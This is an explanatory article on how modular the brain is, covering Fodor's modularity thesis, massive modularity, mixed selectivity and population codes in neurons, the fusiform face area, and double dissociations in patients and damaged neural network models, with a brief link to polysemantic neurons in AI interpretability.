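# How modular is the brain? Mixed selectivity, distributed coding and the picture used in AI interpretability

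## What do neuroscientists mean by a module and by a distributed code?

Modularity is the idea that a mind or brain consists, at least in part, of separate specialised components, which cognitive scientists call modules. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) traces the idea back to Aristotle's mental "faculties" and to Franz Joseph Gall, who proposed around the end of the eighteenth century that people have one faculty for music, another for mathematics and so on. Gall is associated with phrenology, and when scientists abandoned phrenology they also abandoned the faculties. The idea of specialised parts returned with the cognitive psychology of the 1950s, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it much of its modern vocabulary in his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983).

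Other researchers record from single nerve cells in the brain of a monkey or a rat doing a task. They often find cells whose activity depends on several things at once, such as what the animal sees and what it has to do about it. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, describe this mixing as "emerging as the norm in many brain areas". Information in such an area lies in the joint activity of many cells, which neuroscientists call a distributed code. Whether distributed codes conflict with a modular brain depends on which kind of module one means, and there are at least four.

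### Four senses of "module"

For Fodor, a module is a mental system distinguished mainly by informational encapsulation, which means that while it works it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they match, so that knowledge has evidently not reached the visual system. Encapsulation is the most important of the nine features Fodor lists. Another is domain specificity, a system's restriction to one kind of input or problem, such as faces or speech. People easily confuse the two, but Samuels explains that domain specificity limits what a system can take in, while encapsulation limits what else it can consult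 once it has started.

Evolutionary psychologists use the word more loosely, for any mental mechanism with an evolved function, meaning an effect that led natural selection to favour it among human ancestors. A mechanism for reasoning about social exchange would be an example, if people have one. Such a module may draw on anything the person knows and accept many kinds of input, and it counts as a module because of its evolutionary history. Evolutionary psychologists use this looser sense deliberately, because many of them hold that the mind consists largely or wholly of modules, a view known as massive modularity, which hardly anyone finds plausible for modules of Fodor's stricter kind.

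In brain imaging, a module is usually a patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby cells, so it shows which patches are more active in one condition than in another. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) showed people pictures of faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active for faces. They located this area separately in each person, then ran further tests on that area alone. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributes the paper's influence more to this method and the picture of the mind it led to than to the specific findings.

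Network neuroscientists mean something else again. They model the brain as a set of nodes joined by links. In *A Tri-network Model of Human Semantic Processing* the nodes are brain regions, and researchers measure the links either by tracing bundles of nerve fibres or by checking which regions' activity rises and falls together while a person rests. A module is then a community of nodes with much denser links among themselves than to the rest of the network. Sporns and Betzel (2015), in *Modular Brain Networks*, regard such communities as major building blocks of the brain's networks. A common way to find them is to search for the division of the network that gives the highest value of a score, Q:

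Q = (1/2μ) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − γPᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the measured strength of the link between regions i and j, and Pᵢⱼ is the strength expected under a chosen chance model. The term δ equals 1 when both regions belong to the same community and 0 otherwise, so only links inside communities count. Dividing by 2μ, twice the total weight of all the links, puts different networks on one scale. The parameter γ controls how large the communities are. *Efficient coding in the economics of human brain connectomics* keeps γ at its default value of 1, but researchers can choose another value, which can split the same brain into more or fewer modules.

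### Recognising a face

Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second and feels like one act, so it is a good example of how much the four senses can differ.

Even if the fusiform face area responds to faces more than to anything else, the mental system for perceiving faces may not be encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Levin and Banaji (2006) in which the racial category people assigned to a face affected how light or dark they reported its skin to be, even though the faces were equally bright. If the category changed what people saw, then the face system used information from elsewhere in the mind and fails Fodor's test, but the patch of cortex is no less specialised. Sceptics attribute such effects to judgement, memory or attention rather than to a change in seeing itself, so the question is open.

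Conversely, a face system could be unaffected by a person's beliefs and still run on cortex that does other work. Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2000 that the fusiform face area is also active when people look at cars and birds. This overlap is evidence against a region dedicated to faces, but it is not evidence against encapsulation.

*Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes two competing accounts of where the region's specialisation comes from. Supporters of face specificity hold that the area handles faces or face-like objects in particular, and that this is probably genetic. Supporters of the expertise account reply that people look at faces every day from birth, and that long practice could produce the same result. If the expertise account is right, people have a specialised region for faces even though natural selection never produced a mechanism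 for faces.

Some evidence suggests that the fusiform face area can come to prefer faces without visual experience of them. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught people who had been blind from early life to tell schematic faces from houses and other shapes, using a device that turns images into sound. The left fusiform face area then responded more strongly to the sound-encoded faces. This counts against the view that the area's preference comes from years of looking at faces, though the participants had been trained, and blind people can learn shapes by touch.

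An evolved mechanism could also exist without a specialised patch of cortex. Newborn babies already turn towards faces. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* attributes this bias to evolved structures beneath the cortex, which would keep the baby looking at faces and so provide the experience that cortical specialisation later develops from.

The network sense of "module" gives yet another answer, mostly because it works at a coarser grain. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* describes earlier work by Meunier and colleagues that divided the resting brain into three major modules: one probably for movement and hearing, one probably for vision, and one spanning frontal, cingulate and parietal regions. A face area would be a small part of the visual module rather than a module of its own. Face perception does involve several regions, and *Predicting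 Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* lists a "core system" of three, the fusiform face area, the occipital face area and part of the superior temporal sulcus. But the regions in a network module must be more densely linked to one another than to other regions, and three regions can cooperate on a task without meeting that condition.

### Firing rates and selectivity

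All four senses concern whole systems or large pieces of tissue. The evidence for distributed codes comes mostly from a much finer scale.

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that each last about a thousandth of a second. To record them, an experimenter lowers a very thin electrode into the brain until its tip is close to a cell, amplifies the voltage there and picks out the spikes, using their shape to tell one cell from another. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, so 12 spikes in half a second is a rate of 24. The count varies even when the same picture is shown again, so experimenters repeat each condition many times and average the results.

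The method requires surgery, so most such studies use animals or the few patients who already have electrodes in their brains before an operation, as Taylor and Xu (2024) point out in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*. fMRI needs no surgery and covers many areas at once, but in less detail. Taylor and Xu measured cubes of tissue 1.5 millimetres on a side, each containing many thousands of neurons.

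A neuron is selective for a variable if its firing rate depends on that variable. In Taylor and Xu's experiment, people looked at pictures from eight categories, including cats and cars, while doing one of two tasks. Both tasks used the same pictures. In the oddball task, people pressed a button when a picture came from a different category than the others in its block. In the one-back task, they pressed it when exactly the same picture appeared twice in a row. The table illustrates selectivity with firing rates, in spikes per second, for four imaginary neurons in such an experiment.

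| Neuron | Cat, oddball | Car, oddball | Cat, one-back | Car, one-back | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | pure |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | linear mixed |
| C | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | linear mixed |
| D | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | nonlinear mixed |

Neuron A has pure selectivity: its rate depends on the picture and ignores the task. Neurons B and C have linear mixed selectivity. Both picture and task matter, but their effects simply add up:

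rate = baseline + effect of the picture + effect of the task

Neuron B's response to a car in the oddball task is 10. Showing a cat instead adds 10 and switching to the one-back task adds 10, so a cat in the one-back task should give 30, and it does. Neuron C follows the same rule, except that the one-back task subtracts 10.

No such sum fits neuron D. It fires more for the cat in the oddball task and more for the car in the one-back task, so the effect of the picture reverses with the task. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means that the neuron's response depends on a combination of variables and is not the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this an interaction. The most familiar example is a cell that fires for only one combination, but Taylor and Xu stress that the concept is broader.

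These labels depend partly on which variables the experimenter chooses. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to those two variables, but may count as unmixed if the experimenter instead uses the value of an action, which combines them.

### Distributed codes and linear readouts

Neuron B fires at a rate of 20 both for a cat in the oddball task and for a car in the one-back task, so its rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. Neuron C is ambiguous in the same way. But the two rates together specify both the picture and the task. Their sum is 50 for a cat and 30 for a car in either task, and B's rate minus C's is −10 in the oddball task and +10 in the one-back task, whichever picture is shown.

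That is a small example of a distributed code, which neuroscientists also call a population code. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) explains the classic real example, which comes from motor cortex, the strip of the brain that controls movement. Each neuron fires most for movement in one direction, and fires less the further the coming movement is from that direction. Adding up one arrow per neuron, each pointing in the neuron's preferred direction with a length proportional to its firing rate, recovers the movement. If one cell stands for "up", another stands for "right" and both fire equally, the sum points diagonally. If the "right" cell fires twice as fast, the sum points further to the right. Many more neurons take part than are needed to specify a direction, and the surplus makes the code less sensitive to noise.

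Distributed codes also occur where single cells look easy to interpret. The hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory and navigation, contains "place cells", each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Kaufman and colleagues report that even after discarding every place cell from the data, researchers can still work out the animal's position from the remaining cells.

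Adding up rates and checking the total, as with neurons B and C, is a linear readout. It multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, sums the results and compares the total with a threshold. For cat against car the weights are 1 and 1 and the threshold is 40; for the task they are 1 and −1 and the threshold is 0. Neuroscientists favour this method because a single neuron further along could do roughly the same thing. A neuron adds up its inputs through connections of different strengths and fires when the total is high enough. The distinctions a linear readout can make depend on how varied the population's patterns are (their dimensionality), and nonlinear neurons like D can add to that variety. A successful readout on a researcher's computer shows that the information is present in the recorded cells, but further experiments are needed to establish whether the animal's brain uses it.

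### Prefrontal and parietal cortex

Researchers first defined mixed selectivity in neurons of the frontal cortex, and much of the argument still concerns prefrontal and parietal cortex. Prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Neuroscientists associate it with keeping goals and rules in mind, holding information over short delays, planning and choosing between actions. Parietal cortex lies towards the top and back of the head, in front of the visual areas. Its back portion, posterior parietal cortex, helps to keep track of where things are, direct attention and guide the eyes and hands. Fodor thought that reasoning and decision-making were not modular, which is partly why results from these areas carry such weight.

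According to Taylor and Xu, earlier fMRI studies found that task strongly affects how human posterior parietal cortex represents objects, while regions on the underside and side of the brain represent them in much the same way whatever the task. Those studies often had people attend to different parts of the image in different tasks, so the visual input may have differed too. Taylor and Xu therefore matched what people attended to across their two tasks. In 13 participants, they found moderate but statistically significant signs of nonlinear mixing of category and task in both sets of regions. In the regions on the underside and side, the pattern of responses shifted with the task but the categories kept their relative similarity to one another, whereas in the parietal regions those similarities changed. Because these are fMRI results, they are evidence about clusters of neurons and only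 indirectly about single cells.

### Artificial networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Each simple unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and researchers can read the activity of every unit without electrodes. As in neuroscience, they have recordings from many units but no labels for what each one represents. The two fields also share some history, since Kaufman and colleagues trace the idea that mixing is useful to the perceptron, an early artificial network. Interpretability researchers have found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Some researchers explain these neurons by superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units.

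## What did Fodor claim, and why did others say the whole mind is modular?

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor claimed that the mental systems behind perception and language are modules but that those behind belief and reasoning are not. Some critics denied that even perception is modular in his sense. Evolutionary psychologists and some philosophers instead extended modularity to the whole mind, though they had to change the word's meaning to do so.

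### Fodor's nine marks

Fodor listed nine features of modules rather than giving a strict definition. He counted a system as modular "to some interesting extent" if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. The table lists the features in his order, with examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes some from Fodor and others from later research.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
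|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow range of inputs or problems | Separate systems for colour, visual shape, sentences, faces and voices |
| Mandatory operation | The system starts when a suitable input arrives and runs to the end | English speakers can't hear spoken English as mere noise |
| Limited central accessibility | People can't observe the steps before the final output | Listeners are aware of a sentence's meaning but not of the stages of analysis that lead to it |
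| Fast processing | The system takes half a second or less | People who repeat speech while hearing it lag about a quarter of a second behind |
| Informational encapsulation | The system can't use information held elsewhere in the mind | The Müller-Lyer illusion survives measuring the lines |
| Shallow outputs | The results are cheap to compute and fairly general | "Dog" could be an output of vision, but "proton" could not |
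| Fixed neural architecture | The system runs on its own dedicated circuits | Colour vision in V4, a visual area |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove one ability and spare the rest | Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but little else |
| Characteristic development | The system matures on much the same schedule in everyone | Children say single words at 12 months and use complex grammar at 24 |

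Encapsulation, the most important mark, helps explain several others. A system that can use only a small store of information has less to search, so it can work quickly and with little computation. If it also has no access to what a person wants, it runs automatically, even when the person wants it to stop.

Fodor's example is the parser, which works out the structure of a sentence using only the sounds that reach it and the grammar stored inside it. An encapsulated system can therefore hold a great deal of knowledge, but it can't draw on knowledge stored elsewhere in the mind. Limited central accessibility restricts the flow of information in the opposite direction, from the system to the rest of the mind.

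Fodor argued against a school of psychology called the New Look, whose members saw perception and thought as continuous. In his summary of the book, *Précis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he agreed with them that perception involves inference, because the senses supply incomplete evidence and the visual system has to work out what is there. But he denied that this leaves perception open to whatever the person believes or wants, since a parser, for example, draws inferences only from its own premises.

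### Why Fodor thought reasoning was different

Fodor divided the mind into three stages. The sense organs convert light, sound and so on into signals the mind can use. Input systems turn those signals into hypotheses about the world, for instance that there is a dog by the gate. Central systems then decide what to believe and what to do.

Fodor argued that central systems cannot be encapsulated, because deciding what to believe has two properties that require access to information from across the mind. He called the first "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Someone who wonders whether the neighbours are away might consider the closed curtains, a remark about Spain a month ago and the dates of the school holidays, and they cannot know in advance which facts will matter. He called the second "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V.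 Quine. How strongly a person should believe something depends partly on their beliefs as a whole, for example on whether accepting it would simplify those beliefs or force the person to give up many of them. Since Fodor required modules to be encapsulated, he concluded that central systems are not modules.

Fodor's argument relies on an analogy with science, where a finding in botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. Scientists have years and many colleagues to help them find such connections. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella has neither, and may consult only a few obvious facts. But the argument only requires everyday reasoning to draw on a wider range of information than an encapsulated system could, even if that range is narrower than in science. It is hard to deny that everyday reasoning meets this requirement.

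Fodor also thought it plausible that specialised wiring in the brain usually accompanies limits on the flow of information. For reasoning, where nearly every process can use nearly all the available data, he wrote that "neural equipotentiality is what you would expect", meaning that one piece of the tissue behind reasoning could do much the same work as another. He thought that researchers who study the mind through brain structure would therefore learn little about thought.

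Fodor was equally pessimistic about computer models of reasoning, because science works best on parts that behave roughly the same in isolation as they do within the whole system, and he did not think central systems have such parts. His half-joking "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" was that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

### Is perception really encapsulated?

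The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2006) disputed the first half of Fodor's claim, arguing that perceptual and linguistic systems rarely have the features on the list and, in particular, that they are not encapsulated. Part of his evidence is that the senses influence one another. In the McGurk effect, for example, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da".

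Fodor can answer that speech perception may be one system that takes in both sounds and lip movements, so nothing has come in from outside it. But that answer doesn't fit every case. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps often report two flashes. If an experimenter brushes a visible rubber hand in time with a person's own hidden hand, the rubber hand can come to seem like the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible candidate for a single specialised system that takes in both kinds of information in these cases.

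Prinz also argues that meaning affects what people hear. If an experimenter replaces the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, listeners still hear the whole word. Prinz attributes this to their understanding of the sentence. A defender of Fodor can attribute it instead to a list of English words inside the language system, since only one word fits. That explanation is harder to apply to a recording in which the first sound of "*eel" is missing. Listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Both are English words, so a list of words can't explain why listeners hear one rather than the other.

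A defender could reply that the language system also stores the association between "wheel" and "axle". But each such reply puts more knowledge inside the module. Without an independent way to say where the module ends, the claim that it is encapsulated rules out less and less.

Evidence that beliefs and desires change perception is weaker than it first seemed. Besides the experiment on race and skin tone, researchers have reported that desirable objects look closer and that a target looks farther away to people who have been throwing a heavy ball at it. In a follow-up to the ball experiment, researchers told people to go only by how things looked, and the effect did not appear, so throwing the heavy ball had probably changed people's judgement and not their vision. Influence between the senses is better established, but a visual system could use information from hearing without being affected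 by anything the person believes.

Another difficulty concerns development. Marshall Segall and colleagues (1966) found that adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and that some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Within a culture, children are usually more susceptible than adults. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich (2006) took this to show that long experience can shape the visual system, which counts against the idea that it merely develops on a fixed schedule. They also cautioned that the differences seem to arise during a particular stage of childhood, and that nothing in the findings suggests an adult can learn to see the lines as equal just by being told that they are. The findings therefore count more against Fodor's ninth mark, a characteristic pace and sequence of development, than against his fifth,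 informational encapsulation.

One way to accommodate them is to say that the visual system is a module whose settings depend on experience. Language would be a similar case if linguists such as Noam Chomsky are right that all children share an innate grammar and their surroundings only determine which language they learn. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed a larger change to Fodor's picture in *Beyond Modularity* (1992). She argued that infants begin with biases towards certain kinds of input, and that modules, where adults have them, form gradually during development. On her view, a specialised system in an adult is no evidence that the system was there at birth. Newborns' bias towards faces fits her account well.

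### Arguments for a wholly modular mind

Fodor's work on modularity was especially influential among evolutionary psychologists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, but many of them concluded that the whole mind is modular, which he rejected. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that even the parts that reason, plan and decide are modular.

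To claim that the whole mind is modular, defenders of this view had to get around Fodor's argument about belief. Carruthers did so by loosening the definition of encapsulation. Fodor's version, which Carruthers calls narrow-scope, shuts out all outside information. Wide-scope encapsulation means only that there is some outside information a system can't use. For example, a system for choosing food that could draw on memories of past meals but not on knowledge of geometry would be encapsulated only in the wide sense. A reasoning system can be a module under this looser definition, but not under Fodor's, so his argument about his own kind of module still stands.

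Supporters of massive modularity have offered several arguments that reasoning systems are modules in the looser sense.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1992) argued that natural selection would have favoured a mind made up of many specialised mechanisms, like the blades of a Swiss Army knife. Human ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates, and they argued that specialised mechanisms solve such problems more quickly, efficiently and reliably than general ones. Samuels (2000) objected that a few general mechanisms with a library of specialised programs might do just as well, since one computer chip can run both a chess program and a tax program. Even if people evolved special knowledge about snakes, they may not have evolved a separate mechanism for using it.

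Carruthers also argued from computation. If the mind is a computational system, its processes must finish in a reasonable time, and a process that had to consult everything a person knows would take too long. He concluded that the mind must consist of systems that are encapsulated at least in the wide sense, and is therefore probably modular. Samuels objected to this argument too, in 2005. A mental system could have access to everything in memory while searching very little of it, just as a reader with access to every book in a library doesn't have to read them all to answer a question.

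Even if that objection fails, the conclusion does not follow, because wide-scope encapsulation is a weak condition. Fodor himself said that central systems can't observe the inner steps of perception, so there is some information they can't use, and they already count as encapsulated in the wide sense.

Carruthers also argues from evolution. Complex living things evolve a bit at a time, which he thinks is possible only if natural selection can change one part without upsetting the others. The mind is complex and it evolved, so he concludes that it probably consists of parts that can change separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections from James Woodward and Fiona Cowie (2004). The first is that many traits can't change separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. The second is that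 there seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without the others growing too, so a change that improved one mental ability would probably affect others.

The philosopher Robert Wilson (2008) drew a fourth argument out of Carruthers's book. The argument is that animal minds are massively modular and human minds developed from them by small steps, so human minds are probably massively modular too. But the evidence about animals mostly shows that their learning mechanisms are specialised for certain problems, which is not enough for modularity even as Carruthers defines it. Also, a long series of small changes can remove a feature that no single change would remove.

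Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) is a reply to the view that the whole mind is modular. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) quotes a sentence that sums up one of his objections: "Mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't". The reasoning goes back to his 1983 book. The outputs of different modules have to be combined somewhere, and whatever combines them must have access to information from more than one domain. For example, a person who meets a former colleague in the street has to combine a face, a voice and the memory of an old quarrel before deciding whether to stop.

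This point is strong against Cosmides and Tooby because it is compatible with selection having produced many specialised mechanisms, and rules out only a mind made entirely of them. It also works against the argument from gradual evolution, since one of the parts that evolved could be a general reasoner. It is weaker against Carruthers, who can agree that some modules combine information from several domains. His modules only have to lack access to some information, and Fodor's point shows that a mechanism must use information from more than one domain, not that it must have access to all information.

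Fodor and Carruthers both think that a process that depends on everything a person knows is very hard to compute. Carruthers infers that human thought doesn't work that way. Fodor infers that computational models describe such processes badly. He would sooner give up the hope of explaining all thought by computation than the idea that people can use anything they know to solve a problem. Samuels's objection suggests that neither conclusion has to follow, though nobody has shown in detail how people find the few relevant facts among the many they know.

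### Modules as functions

Carruthers had to drop most of Fodor's nine marks of a module to make massive modularity plausible. He first kept five, then dropped domain specificity, automatic operation and dedicated neural tissue. The remaining two were that damage could impair a module separately and that the rest of the mind has no access to its inner workings. He thought critics held him to the old list unfairly, and wrote that many philosophers "remain strangely fixated on Fodor's original analysis". Fodor designed that analysis for systems such as vision and touch, and Carruthers thinks anyone applying it to systems that form beliefs would obviously have to change it.

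Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban (2006) went further and defined a module simply as a functionally specialised mechanism, which is the loose sense common among evolutionary psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Steven Pinker's 1997 book among the works that advocated massive modularity. But in remarks that the blog Why Evolution Is True published in 2020 (*Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper*), Pinker called "module" a misleading metaphor and preferred to talk about specialisation instead. He also believed that Fodor had coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse.

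The looser definition makes massive modularity easier to believe but less informative. Few people doubt that the mind contains mechanisms with different functions, and some critics accused evolutionary psychologists of retreating to that claim. The evolutionary psychologists answered that they had meant the looser definition all along.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two sides have been talking past each other because they describe the mind at different levels. They distinguish three levels. The intentional level includes a person who sees, believes and decides. The functional level has no such person, only mechanisms that produce certain outputs from certain inputs. The implementational level consists of cells, chemicals and electrical signals.

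Seeing can be described at three levels. "I see objects without trying" is an intentional description. A functional description would give the steps by which mechanisms find edges, judge depth and classify objects. An implementational description would start with light striking molecules in the retina. All three can be true at once, just as "back pain" and "a pinched nerve" can both describe the same patient's condition.

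According to Pietraszewski and Wertz, Fodor's modules belong to the intentional level because they are the parts of the mind outside the control and view of a central self. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no central self. Pietraszewski and Wertz say that at this level, the claim that the mind consists entirely of evolved functions, by-products and noise is "boringly axiomatic" and follows from Darwin's theory of natural selection. They recommend that psychologists stop using "module" without saying which level they mean.

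In his reply, Egeland agrees that people have used the word inconsistently but denies that this explains the whole dispute. He accuses the two psychologists of relying on false premises and overlooking real empirical disagreements. One of their examples is a 2012 article by Dan Chiappe and Russell Gardner, who wrote that "we" sometimes have to think about a new problem and gain insight into it. As Egeland reconstructs their argument, the two psychologists treat this "we" as part of the evidence that critics of massive modularity are working at the intentional level. That is weak evidence, since almost everyone writes this way. Egeland also mentions another reading of Fodor, on which his central systems do not presuppose a self, and he thinks that Fodor quite clearly works at the functional level in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*.

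The example of the parser supports Egeland on this point. The rule that the parser can use only sounds and grammar concerns its inputs and stored information, and it makes sense without assuming a self that the parser is hidden from. If encapsulation is a functional property, then Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists can disagree about the same thing, such as whether the mechanisms people use for reasoning draw on nearly everything they know.

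Darwin's theory also doesn't settle how specialised the mind's mechanisms are. Natural selection could have produced a mind with one very general learning mechanism or a mind with a thousand narrow ones. Both would consist of evolved functions, and the argument over massive modularity was largely about which is closer to the truth.

### What each view predicts about neurons

Most of these positions are about the organisation of the mind, and they say surprisingly little about individual cells.

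Fodor's account of perception makes the clearest predictions. Neurons in an input system's circuit should serve only that system. If the system is encapsulated, an animal's beliefs and desires should not alter the processing that leads to the system's output. But the account doesn't predict whether a neuron inside the system should respond to one property of the input or to several. A cell in an encapsulated visual system could combine colour and shape in any way, because the system has access to both.

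Fodor predicted that the brain tissue used for reasoning would have little local specialisation. This doesn't imply that its neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to several variables. If cells that responded only to rules, only to colours or only to rewards were scattered evenly through a region, any patch of it would be about as useful as any other. Neurons with mixed selectivity would fit Fodor's picture, but he gave no reason to expect them rather than scattered cells that each respond to only one variable.

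Carruthers first linked modules to particular neural structures, which could be spread out in space, and then allowed modules to share parts. A neuron that takes part in two functions is therefore not evidence against his view. But his view does require that damage could impair one function and leave others mostly intact, so it would be wrong if every mental function depended equally on the same cells.

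If Karmiloff-Smith is right, circuits that are specialised in adults should be less specialised in infants and become more so with experience. Recordings from adult monkeys can't test this, because they show only the end of the process.

Neither Barrett and Kurzban's definition nor the computational theory of mind that Pinker shares with Fodor implies anything about how neurons should respond. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, a reply to Fodor, Pinker credits him with a sense of "computation" broad enough to include systems that work in parallel or with continuous quantities. A row of specialised cells could carry out a computation in this sense, and so could a distributed code. Pietraszewski and Wertz also place neurons and functions at different levels of description. A mechanism for detecting snakes would be a module in Barrett and Kurzban's sense whether it was a cluster of cells that do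 nothing else or a pattern of activity across thousands of cells that also help with other tasks.

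## What do brain damage and brain scans show about specialised regions?

Two of Fodor's nine marks of a module concern the brain. A module runs on its own circuits, and damage can remove one ability while sparing the rest. Neurologists have looked for these selective losses since the nineteenth century, and since the 1990s researchers have used scanners to look for dedicated circuits in healthy people. Both methods have found specialisation, but both can make the brain look more neatly divided than it is.

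### Double dissociations

A patient who has lost one mental ability to brain damage and kept another is weak evidence for specialised regions, because the lost ability may just be the harder one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to an injured knee. Someone with the injury may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the knee, though both activities use it. Neuropsychologists, who study the mental effects of brain damage, therefore look for a second patient with the reverse pattern. The two patients together form a double dissociation.

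Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. After brain damage, patient KT could read all regular words (like "tint") and made-up words (like "wint"), but only 47% of irregular words (like "pint"). Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

Difficulty alone can't easily explain both patients, because if made-up words were harder than irregular ones, KT should have struggled with them too. Max Coltheart and colleagues (1993) explained the pair with two separate systems, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules linking letters to sounds. On this account, KT has lost the whole-word system and relies on the rules, which work for "tint" and "wint" but give the wrong sound for "pint". WB has lost the rules and can read only words already in memory.

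Some double dissociations are weaker evidence than this. For example, a mildly injured patient might score 90% on one task and 60% on another, while a severely injured patient scores 20% and 40%. The patients do better on different tasks, but the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both. Damage to a single system could produce these scores if performance on the first task holds up at first and then collapses. The evidence is stronger when each patient outscores the other on one task. KT was far better than WB at reading made-up words, and WB, who scored 90% on real words overall, was probably better at irregular ones.

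Even so, KT's pattern may not require a separate look-up system. Bullinaria and others have trained artificial networks to turn spelling into sound. Such a network adjusts the strength of its connections a little after each word, so learning one word affects others. Practice on "dint" improves its reading of "tint", practice on "pint" makes it worse, and practice on "comb" makes little difference. Because regular words support one another, they survive more damage than irregular words. Like patients such as KT, the damaged network pronounces irregular words as if they were regular. WB's pattern did not appear when Bullinaria damaged these networks.

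### Plaut's simulation

*Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), by the cognitive scientist David Plaut, questions whether double dissociations imply separate parts. Plaut damaged a network that he and Tim Shallice had built for *Deep dyslexia* (1993). People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning when they read, such as saying "tree" for "forest". Bullinaria describes two patients with opposite difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

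The network learned to read 40 words. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for elements of meaning and 61 for sounds, with small layers of ten units in between. Some of these layers contained "clean-up" units, which exchanged signals with the meaning or sound units and pulled a rough answer towards the nearest one the network had learned. Concrete words had more elements of meaning than abstract words. Plaut and Shallice did not reserve any part of the network for either kind of word.

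The network mostly lost abstract words when Plaut removed connections between the letter units and the next layer, and mostly lost concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning. This happened because concrete words, which have many elements of meaning, relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters.

Bullinaria thinks this disagreement is mainly about the word "module". The two parts of the network that Plaut damaged do different work, so one could call them modules, but neither handles only abstract words or only concrete words. A researcher who saw only the two patterns of errors and inferred a separate store for each kind of word would be wrong about how the network works.

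According to Malharin and colleagues, Plaut's simulations also showed, more troublingly, that damage to the same set of connections could produce either pattern, depending on which connections were lost. They tested this in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units, in which the letter units connected to the meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and treated the 100 copies as patients. They then randomly removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections.

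In the network, damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse with concrete words. Damage to these connections alone therefore produced a double dissociation. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. The gaps between the two kinds of word were small, however. Malharin and colleagues counted a gap of any size, measured by how far the network's output was from the correct meaning, and none of the 100 copies of the network differed greatly from the rest. The human patients had gaps of 19 and 54 percentage points.

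Results from small networks can also be misleading, because losing one unit can ruin the network's answer to a particular word, as if that unit were a tiny module. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found in 1995 that the double dissociations in their networks turned into single ones as they added units. Bullinaria recommends using tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task requires. He still accepts that damage spread across a large network with no modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequent practice can protect a word as much as regularity does.

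Another problem is how researchers choose their patients. *Double dissociation without modularity* warns against relying on single cases, because equally severe damage to the same place had varied effects. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations came from the two ends of a bell curve. Among many patients with similar injuries, a few will be unusually bad at one task by chance and a few at the other, and researchers are most likely to write about these patients.

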